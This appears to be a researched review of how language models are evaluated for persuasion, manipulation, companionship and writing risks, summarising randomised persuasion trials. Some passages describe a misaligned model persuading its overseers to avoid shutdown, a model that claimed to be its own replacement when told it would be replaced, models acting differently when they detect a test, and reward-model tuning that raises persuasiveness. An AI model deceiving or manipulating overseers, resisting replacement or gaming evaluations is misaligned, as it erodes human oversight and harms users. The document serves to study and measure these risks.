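# Evaluating the conversational and creative abilities of language models for risk

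## Which abilities are tested and what harm each could do

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train some language models further to answer people in conversation, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these chat models. People use them to draft letters, revise for exams and ask about symptoms, and a growing number use them for company. Developers and government institutes test the models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Much of that testing concerns weapons and hacking, which few people have the skills for. Some of it concerns things that many adults do well, such as talking naturally, changing a friend's mind, keeping a lonely person company and writing a good letter.

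How a developer makes a chat model affects what a test of it will find. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to improve its predictions on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any passage but has no consistent way of answering questions. In post-training, the developer gives it one by training it on examples of good answers, then collecting human ratings of its outputs and training it further to produce more of the kind that raters prefer, so if raters like flattery, the model will produce more of it.

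The system prompt comes last and is the easiest part to change. It contains instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins, and the user usually doesn't see it. A bank's system prompt might limit the model to questions about accounts, while a companion app's might give it a name, a life story and an affectionate manner. The same model can behave very differently in the two products, so a test result applies to the model with the instructions used in the test.

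A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to get it to, such as write a letter that would talk a pensioner out of her savings. The model's propensity is how often it writes such letters under stated instructions. A model that refuses nearly every request for one may still write a very good letter when it complies. Harm also requires a person to send the letter and a pensioner to pay. Bengio and colleagues make a similar division for AI systems that might escape human control. They say such a system would need the capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity.

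Evaluators test capability and propensity separately because they require opposite methods. To measure a capability, a tester uses prompts, tools and sometimes extra training to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. To measure a propensity in ordinary use, the tester should leave the model as its users will encounter it. A tester will underestimate capability if the model keeps refusing, and will overestimate propensity by treating the results of heavy elicitation as everyday behaviour.

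### Turning a worry into a claim

The claim "AI could swing elections" is too vague to test as it stands, so an evaluator first writes down a threat model, a path from a capability to a harm that specifies who acts, on whom and how. The evaluator also needs a baseline to compare the language model with. Uplift is the extra success a person gains from the language model over that baseline.

A testable version of the claim might be that a campaign volunteer with no technical training can use this model to hold ten-minute conversations with undecided voters, that those voters will move further towards the candidate than voters who read the campaign's leaflet, and that most of the difference will remain a month later. Each part could be false. The model may do no better than the leaflet, or the shift may fade within a week. Undecided voters may also decline to talk to a chatbot, in which case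 the other results hardly matter.

The table does the same in brief for four abilities that have raised concern. Each row gives one path out of several possible ones.

| Ability | Who acts | Who bears the harm | Path to harm | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A political operator or fraudster who instructs a model to argue for a fixed conclusion | The voter or saver in the conversation | The model answers each objection as it comes up, until the person changes a vote or moves money | Change in belief and in some costly action, against a static text or a human persuader |
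| Humanlike conversation | A scammer who runs many accounts at once | Someone who takes the account for a human being | The victim extends to software the trust owed to a person, then hands over money or a password | Share of people who mistake the model for a human, and share who then comply with a request |
| Sustained companionship | A company that tunes a product for time spent, with no wish to hurt anyone | The user, above all a lonely or ill one | Months of conversation crowd out other people, or confirm a delusion | Loneliness, emotional reliance and time with other people, over weeks, against similar people without the product |
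| Fluent and creative writing | A propagandist or thief who needs many convincing texts | The reader, and anyone whose name the text borrows | Cheap writing makes it practical to invent a separate plausible story for every target | Rate at which readers believe or click, and cost per text, against human writing |

The evidence behind the rows is uneven. For humanlike conversation, the first step towards harm has been measured directly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had talked for five minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o took its text for a human's 77% of the time. This doesn't show that people who make that mistake will then send money. Executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, but the documented cases involve cloned voices and faked video, and nobody has good figures on how common such cases are.

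Concern about the harm that model-written text could do led OpenAI to release GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a more recent example, a phishing email, which is a message meant to trick its reader into giving up a password or clicking a harmful link. A model wrote it using an AI-compiled profile of the target, a researcher. The email compliments the researcher on a recent paper about detecting phishing, proposes a joint project and is signed by an invented research coordinator called James Chen. The model's ability to invent a sender whom this particular reader would want to answer matters more than its grammar.

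A model that writes fluently can also influence the person it writes for. In an experiment with 1,506 participants, people who saw a model's suggestions while writing about social media shifted their opinions by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed that the suggestions favored one side.

### Rational persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Most of the paths in the table involve influencing one person's beliefs or actions, so evaluators need terms for the kinds of influence to worry about. Researchers at Google DeepMind use the definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which sort influence by what it leaves a person able to do. Coercion uses "irresistible incentives", such as the threat of injury. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion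 shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist.

Persuasion in this sense is neutral and can be either rational or manipulative. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince and does so with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Rational persuasion can involve feelings, since a patient can reasonably weigh her fear of an operation. An output is manipulative if it is likely to convince, does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making as a result. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, but much manipulation involves no falsehood. For example, an appeal for money can work on a reader's guilt until he pays, even if every sentence in it is true.

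Philosophers often include intention in their definitions of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one such definition but leave intention out of their own, which is based on what an output is likely to do to the reader's thinking. Their definition can therefore be applied to language models, whose intentions, if they have any, nobody can inspect. Deception is harder to separate from intention, because an honest mistake also leaves people with false beliefs. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they add that they are assuming nothing about consciousness. To distinguish deception from mistakes, a tester can look for a systematic pattern, such as a falsehood that appears when it serves a goal in the instructions and disappears when it does not.

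*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the experimental successor to the 2024 paper, describes coercion as forced restriction of a person's choices, and a chatbot has few means of forcing anyone. Bengio and colleagues recall an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them, though it had no apparent means of doing any of this. El-Sayed and colleagues accordingly list threats among manipulative strategies, with the example of a system that ends the conversation unless the user complies. Most people would find that threat empty, but it may be serious to someone who depends on a companion app, so the border between manipulation and coercion depends partly on the user.

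### Two hard cases

A saver asks a bank's chatbot whether to move her pension into one of the bank's funds. The chatbot replies that the fund has beaten its rivals for five years, that the managers are experienced and that the transfer takes a day. All of this is true and relevant, but the chatbot leaves out the exit fee, which appears in the documents it used.

The chatbot's answer could pass as rational persuasion under these definitions, because it consists of relevant facts. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues also list "cherry-picking" among the mechanisms of persuasion that concern them, because selective information draws attention away from facts that may matter more. It belongs to a group of mechanisms that change the environment in which people choose, which they rank as riskier than personalisation but less risky than deception. A defence lawyer also leaves things out, and few people call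 it manipulation, because the jury knows whose side she is on and will hear from the other side. The chatbot's answer looks worse on both counts. If the saver took it for neutral advice and would have stayed put had she known about the fee, the omission weakened her reasoning and counts as manipulation. If the bank instructed the chatbot to leave her believing that there was no fee, the answer is deception, even though every sentence in it is true.

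Akbulut and colleagues gave one-sided information to everyone in their experiments, including a control group that read cards and never spoke to a model. The comparison could therefore measure only what talking to a model added to the effect of that information.

A chatbot may comfort a user by telling them something false. Suppose a man's dog has died after two days of symptoms, and he asks whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved it. From his description the answer is probably yes, but the chatbot tells him that nothing could have been done.

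Under El-Sayed and colleagues' taxonomy, the falsehood is deception, and therefore manipulation, if it served to console him, even if it was kind. If the model had only repeated a common error about the illness, it would be a mistake. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's account of its research for the general public, describes manipulation more narrowly, as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. The bereaved owner makes no choice, so his case doesn't fit this description, but it would if he got another dog, saw the same symptoms and waited two days again. Researchers call the habit behind such answers sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. An evaluator does best to record the falsehood as deception and to record separately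 whether it led to harm.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues make the same distinction for persuasion in general. Process harm comes from how the influence works. Manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if the resulting decision turns out well, as when a fitness coach shames a client into exercise that does him good. Outcome harm is the harm that follows from the changed belief or action. On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, someone may give sound reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to it.

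They recommend that developers focus on the process, and they argue convincingly that outcomes depend on circumstances a developer cannot see. The same advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and make another, who is already underweight, more ill. A reader of the transcript can spot fearmongering, however, without knowing what happened to the user afterwards. They also argue that manipulation raises the chance of a bad decision, so a developer who reduces it will prevent many outcome harms too. This second argument needs evidence. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics and also measured changes in belief and behaviour. They found that the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict success, so counting tactics cannot replace measuring effects.

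Their experiments measure each of the two harms by proxy. Propensity, the frequency of manipulative cues in the model's text, is the proxy for process harm. Efficacy, the change in people's beliefs or actions after contact with the model compared with a baseline, is the proxy for outcome harm. Efficacy is the less exact proxy because good arguments also change minds, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The outcomes measured are also mild, since research ethics rules out experiments that seriously harm participants. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm".

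### Misuse, ordinary use and a model's own ends

Persuasion can do harm in three settings. The harm may come from a criminal or from no person at all, and an experiment that suits one setting can be nearly useless for the others.

In misuse, someone deliberately uses the model to influence others. Bengio and colleagues cite fraudsters who talk people into sending money or sensitive information, and political actors who may use AI to spread extremist views. To test for this, the evaluator acts as the abuser. King describes Google DeepMind's experiments as simulated misuse, in which researchers explicitly told the model to manipulate people. The evaluator should give the model all the help a determined abuser could, then measure how much human participants' beliefs or actions change. The right baseline is whatever the abuser would otherwise have used, perhaps a hired writer or last year's model.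 Testing whether the developer's safeguards would have stopped the abuser requires a separate experiment.

To measure manipulation in ordinary use, the evaluator needs to test the product as sold, under its own system prompt and in conversations like those its customers have, and count how often the model manipulates users unprompted. Instructing the model to persuade would spoil the test. Some suspected causes are commercial. Bengio and colleagues report that products tuned for engagement can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs, and that companies have begun to place sponsored content in chat conversations. Training on users' approval may be another cause, because it can reward a model for telling people what they want to hear.

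Companionship is mostly a concern in ordinary use. AI companions are chatbots designed for emotional engagement, and some have tens of millions of users. In a survey of 404 regular users, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing, ahead of companionship. People also grow attached to general assistants. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users, and signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania in about 0.07%. Based on the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues report, those shares are roughly one million and 490,000 people.

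Neither figure measures the chatbot's effect on its users. People with existing difficulties tend to use chatbots more heavily, so heavy users would show more distress even if the product were harmless. Some studies link heavy companion use to loneliness and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. Journalists have reported suicides and psychosis in the context of chatbot use, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that such use causes any particular mental health problem. To test whether the product causes harm, an evaluator has to assign people to it at random and follow them for weeks, which is not done in a half-hour persuasion trial.

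El-Sayed and colleagues see process harm in AI companionship even when the outcome is good. They hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so affectionate talk from them always risks creating a false belief. People can disagree about how much deception remains when the user knows the companion is software and enjoys it anyway.

The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one whose training has left it with a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among seven capabilities that could help a system escape human control, along with deception and evading oversight. The target would be the engineer who could shut the system down or the reviewer who approves its release, rather than a voter or a lonely user. A suitable test gives the model a task in a simulated workplace, makes the task conflict with its overseer's wishes, and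 records whether the model tries to change the overseer's mind. In a related experiment, researchers instructed Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs and then showed it messages about its coming replacement. It replied that it believed it was already the new model. Such an experiment shows what a model can do under pressure, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do without the instruction.

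Leading models increasingly produce text that identifies an evaluation as a test, and they can behave differently when they do. This is a flaw in even a well-designed workplace simulation, because a model that never tried to win over its overseer may have behaved that way only because it identified the simulation as a test. The flaw matters less for misuse. Trials with voters, for example, largely avoid it because the evaluator openly tells the model what to do and observes the effect on people.

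### Whether these abilities are hazards at all

A sceptic can say that none of this belongs beside tests for biological weapons, since teachers, advertisers and relatives all persuade people, and some people pay a coach to persuade them to lose weight or learn a skill. Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In one experiment, conversations with GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. But the same ability could argue a person into a conspiracy theory, and Bengio and colleagues concede that limits on manipulation would probably curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

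Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the sceptical view, at least up to December 2025, when the evidence in their report ends. AI companies that investigated influence operations run on their models found little sign that people had shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and cheaper writing doesn't reduce that cost. Outside experiments, people also encounter opposing views and have more to lose from a wrong belief.

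On the other side, El-Sayed and colleagues point to features that an advertisement lacks. A chat model can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long period of use it can influence someone in steps too small to notice. Most of these conversations happen without human review. Training could also strengthen the ability. An earlier forum essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, called persuasion and manipulation a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for application" of models that are hard to align with human intentions. Later experiments support the claim about training, since models became more persuasive when researchers trained them on whether the user had been convinced. The usual protections look weak. Labels that mark text as AI-generated have not reduced manipulation, and people who know AI well or use it often are as easily deceived as anyone else.

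The sceptic's point about benefits is a good reason not to train persuasion out of a model entirely after a troubling result, but it is a poor reason not to measure persuasion, because a developer who never measures it can't tell helpful coaching from deception. The point about distribution is harder to answer. Researchers pay people to talk with a model, while a propagandist still has to find a way to reach them. A trial can show that a conversation changes voters' minds, but the evaluator needs other evidence to estimate how many voters would ever have that conversation.

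## Measuring persuasion in randomised trials

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a campaign chatbot moves undecided voters further than a leaflet does. Researchers randomly assign voters to talk to the model or read the leaflet, then compare the two groups' opinions. The groups should differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. A much larger difference probably comes from the conversation.

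*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three trials of this kind, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Like most teams in this field, the team preregistered its trials, publishing its plan before collecting data so that it could not quietly change the question after seeing the results.

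### Issues and starting attitudes

If nearly everyone already agrees with a statement, even an excellent argument will barely raise average agreement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues therefore chose ten positions with moderate public support in YouGov polls for their first trial, while also aiming to balance left and right. Opinions on those ten issues could happen to be unusually easy to shift, so they later widened the set to about 700. GPT-4o drafted many of these, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand. The wider set gives a more general answer, though it probably includes questions that few people had thought about before, on which opinions may be easy to shift.

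*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) used real elections instead: the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Voters have firmer views of candidates than of most policies, and the outcome measured is closer to what people fear. A third approach, used in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), is a quiz in which persuaders argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Because the answers can be checked, a quiz can separate truthful from deceptive persuasion, which a question about tax policy can't, but few people care much about a trivia answer.

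Most teams record each person's attitude before the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with three related statements from 0 to 100 and to write an explanation. With a starting score, a team can see whose attitude changed and estimate the effect more precisely. But asking beforehand may alert people to what the study is about, and some will stick to their first answer to look consistent. A team that wants to avoid this can ask only afterwards, but will need more participants.

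Starting scores also show when participants cannot move any higher on the scale. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, at least half of the participants had already put their chance of voting at 100%. Among Harris supporters who started below 100%, a pro-Harris conversation raised the stated chance of voting by 5.2 points compared with a pro-Trump one, while the difference was 0.5 points among those already at 100%.

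### Assignment and the choice of baseline

A computer assigns participants at random and can randomise several factors at once. In the 2025 trials, it selected the model, the persuasion strategy and whether the model received personal information, so each conversation contributed to several comparisons. Choosing what the control group receives is harder, because a model's measured persuasiveness depends on the baseline.

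The simplest baseline is no persuasion. It shows whether the conversation has any effect, and researchers can compare the result across models and studies. An active control, in which people chat with a model about something neutral, is better. Both groups then spend a quarter of an hour typing and answer the same questions twice, so any effect of doing so cancels out. Neither baseline shows whether a language model is more persuasive than the propaganda people already receive.

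In a trial by Lin and colleagues, Canadians who had talked to a model arguing for Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose model had argued for Pierre Poilievre. This design needs no group that has a neutral conversation, but the difference it measures reflects the effects of both models. Among those who talked to the pro-Carney model, support for him rose by 5.0 points from before the conversation to after it, which is a better guide to what one side could gain alone.

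Comparing a conversation with a static text shows what the conversation adds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message written by the same model that others talked to. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case. A static text is the relevant baseline for the volunteer with the leaflet, provided that it is as good as the leaflet the campaign would print.

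A human persuader is the right baseline if someone misusing a model would otherwise hire people. Laypeople are cheap and plentiful, but those paid a flat fee have little reason to try hard, so outperforming them is weak evidence that a model is persuasive. Liu and colleagues therefore paid persuaders for each success. Outperforming experts is far more informative, but experts are expensive and scarce, so a finding about "canvassers" may rest on fewer than twenty of them, however many conversations each one holds.

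The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those typically observed from video adverts, but other researchers had tested those adverts on other people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in the same trial, and found no evidence that the chatbot did better. On this narrow point, the same-trial comparison is stronger evidence, even though it covered only three issues.

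### How many people a trial needs

Opinions vary far more between people than a conversation changes them, and small trials drown in that variation. Suppose, for illustration, that final attitudes on the 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The researchers want to detect a difference of 2 points between two groups. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call the trial's power. The number needed in each group is

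n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 9,800.

| People in each group | Chance of detecting a true 2-point difference | Smallest observed difference that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 6.9 points |
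| 500 | 24% | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 43% | 2.2 points |
| 2,450 | 80% | 1.4 points |

A trial with 100 people in each group will miss the effect about nine times in ten. When such a trial does find a significant difference, chance must have inflated it to at least 6.9 points, more than three times the true effect (last column). If journals prefer to publish positive results, the small trials in print will exaggerate persuasion. A small trial that finds no significant difference between a model and a human has not shown that they are equally persuasive.

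Adjusting for participants' starting attitudes considerably reduces the number of people a trial needs. If scores before and after correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the unexplained spread from 25 to 15, and about 880 people per group are enough to detect a 2-point effect. Measuring whether the effect lasts takes a larger sample. If only 40% of a 2-point effect survives a month, the trial has to detect a difference of 0.8 points, which without the adjustment requires about 15,300 people per group to complete the follow-up.

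### From the conversation to the debriefing

In the 2025 trials, participants had to exchange at least two turns with the model and could exchange up to ten. They could stop after two without losing their fee, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Letting people leave is more realistic than fixing the length, but a model may then persuade more simply because people enjoy talking to it and stay longer, so the researchers should also report the number of turns.

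Afterwards participants answer the same attitude questions again. This is cheap and sensitive, but answering a question doesn't commit participants to anything. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address, or to give money to the organisation behind it. The conversations moved people to act. However, a conversation's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour, and conversations full of information, which work best on attitudes, worked less well on action. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an opinion scale to measure effects on votes or money.

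A follow-up shows whether the change in people's views lasts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. A longer wait gives better evidence of lasting influence, but fewer people return and more events in between may have affected their views.

The trial ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain what they did. This is difficult because some of the model's claims will have been false, and participants may go home believing them. A general notice that the model was instructed to persuade leaves those beliefs in place, but a point-by-point correction would undo the change that the follow-up is supposed to measure. Researchers could compromise by giving the general notice immediately and the corrections after the follow-up, if an ethics committee accepts the delay.

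### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested the common expectation that bigger models would be the main danger. To isolate the effect of size, they gave identical post-training to a set of open models ranging from tiny to very large. Among these, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.8 points of persuasion. They found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points and its August 2024 version by 8.6, though the two are thought to be the same size. Based on the trend across all models, achieving that 3.2-point difference through scale alone would require roughly a hundred times the computing power of the largest models then available.

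The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught models to copy the style of 9,000 successful conversations, had almost no effect. A reward model, which is a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion, worked better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations, had the persuading model draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the best predicted result. This added 2.3 points to open models on average. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Models that companies had already post-trained gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

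Prompts mattered about as much. The study compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with strategies from political psychology, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing. An instruction to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the listener's views both did worse than the plain instruction.

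The number of facts seems to explain much of this. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between conditions. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada, where a pro-Poilievre model raised his support by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence and by 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them.

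Many of the models' claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of the claims in the 2025 trials passed a check by a model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right under the information prompt and 78% under the others, and the update that made it more persuasive also cut its accuracy by 12.5 points. Lying does not seem to make models more persuasive, since Llama 3.1 405B became less accurate but no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims, though they can still mislead the listener.

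### Why a test of the shipped model can fall short

Suppose a developer tests Llama 3.1 8B with a plain instruction to persuade, measures an effect of 6 points and publishes that as the model's capability. Anyone with the reward model could have reached 9 points. This gap matters most for open models, because users can retrain them and remove any safeguards. It also exists for closed models, because a reward model can choose among draft replies without access to the model's internal workings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

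To estimate how persuasive a model could be, the researchers searched for the most effective combination of model, prompt, personal data and post-training. That combination shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The top result among several hundred combinations is partly luck, so the researchers used one part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive and measured the effect in another. The 15.9-point shift is not an upper limit, because their reward model could choose only among replies to the same prompt, and someone determined to misuse a model would let it choose among prompts as well.

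Elicitation also has to suit the outcome. A tester who uses the information prompt because it changes attitudes most might underestimate how well the model can raise money. Results also go out of date. A measurement of GPT-4o from August 2024 would have been three points out by the following March, with no new model to prompt another test.

The main obstacle to misuse is probably a lack of data. A reward model needs tens of thousands of conversations, each with a record of how much it changed the listener's views. The Institute does not share transcripts from its later experiments, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

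### Models against experts

Out-persuading a bored crowd worker is weak evidence that a model can out-persuade someone who persuades for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on this question, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. Three of them concerned attitudes to British policies. The computer assigned each participant to a human persuader, a neutral control chat, or a current model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

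The researchers took unusual steps to help the humans. They chose their "selected laypeople" through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned more the closer they came to the models' results. Top performers in every expert group could win up to £1,000.

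| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in attitude, against a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Issues four days ahead, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 points |
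| Coached debaters | 43 | As above, then 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |

The models shifted attitudes by about 13 points on average. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, shifted them by an estimated 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

Coaching did not clearly make debaters more persuasive. The tool let 43 returning debaters practise against the model that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

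In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence gap is much better established. Participants were also giving away part of an unexpected £1, which is very different from handing over savings.

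In September 2026 the team contacted all the participants again. Of those in the attitude experiments, 2,782 replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the team detected no remaining effect after four and a half months.

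### Why the experts tied a slower model

Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues delayed some models' replies by about 92 seconds and adjusted their prompts daily until the average length was close to the debaters'. With these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

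Slower models also made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated the slower models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while ratings for understanding and enjoyment dropped only about half as much. Across 13 groups of humans and models, the number of claims predicted nearly 90% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted less. These results suggest that the models were more persuasive because they said more, and that word for word they argued about as well as a well-prepared expert. But the experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which had the larger effect. A long reply that arrives at once may also leave the reader less time to think of objections.

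The unrestricted comparison is the right one for a risk assessment, because the evaluator wants to know what a propagandist gains by using the model in place of hired experts. That gain includes the model's speed, whether or not speed counts as skill. A psychologist interested in rhetorical skill should instead equalise speed and length, and would report a draw. The unrestricted result still needs correcting, because the experiment's software stopped everyone from pasting text and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Real campaign staff would have a file of prepared paragraphs, and increasingly a model to draft them, so the 4.1 points may overstate the model's lead over a professional with ordinary office tools. The experiment also lacks an obvious baseline, which is a human using a model.

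The text format also favoured the language model, because canvassers normally work on doorsteps, where people can see and hear them. All the persuaders here were strangers to the people they talked to, and a trusted friend or family doctor might have done much better.

### Where the results conflict

Other comparisons between models and people have had closer results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools earlier studies. Models were more persuasive than humans in some, equally persuasive in others and less persuasive in the rest. Much of the variation came from differences in context.

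In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed the advice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and that of a paid human persuader 59.9% of the time. Some of this agreement was not due to persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right and so would have agreed with most truthful advice anyway. Truthful advice from Claude raised the score to 82.4%, and deceptive advice lowered it to 55.1%. With human persuaders, the scores were 78.0% and 62.4%. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 was about as persuasive as humans overall and more persuasive only when it argued for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because its human persuaders came from the earlier study and participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

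Claude's lead also shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first. The decline came when the model argued for wrong answers. After people saw through one piece of its bad advice, they followed the model less often, but seeing through a human's bad advice had no such effect. A ten-question quiz gives people chances to notice bad advice that they don't get in a single conversation about housing policy, and real-life persuasion probably includes both situations.

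The two teams also disagree about why the models had an advantage. Liu and colleagues link it to conviction, because Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and these words correlated with success. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues checked this in their own transcripts and found that their models used fewer such words than the humans did, and that the advantage remained after adjusting for them. Volume of information is the better-supported explanation, because the advantage disappeared when the experimenters changed the models' output directly.

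In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each anonymised debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Judges rated it above the humans for clarity and confidence, but not for evidence or originality. The model's age explains part of the difference between this near-even result and the 13 points from the persuasion trial, and so does the format. In a debate, an opponent answers every argument in front of the audience, while in a persuasion trial nobody argues the other side. Voters usually hear both sides, though not necessarily from the same source, so the debate result may be a better guide to a contested campaign and the 13 points to a private chat.

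### The dispute over personalisation

One of the most common fears about AI persuasion is that a model could write a message to exploit one person's weaknesses. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) argue for taking this fear seriously because, unlike earlier methods of tailoring, language models can work without laborious profiling and respond to the listener. They also note the standard objection that tailoring works only if different kinds of people respond differently to the same message, which some researchers doubt. In their debates, GPT-4 was more likely than human opponents to increase agreement.

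Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods of personalisation. They gave models each person's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included facts such as age, education and party, and used a reward model that took the same facts into account. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation did not significantly change vote choice, though it did weaken the stated intention to turn out among one candidate's supporters.

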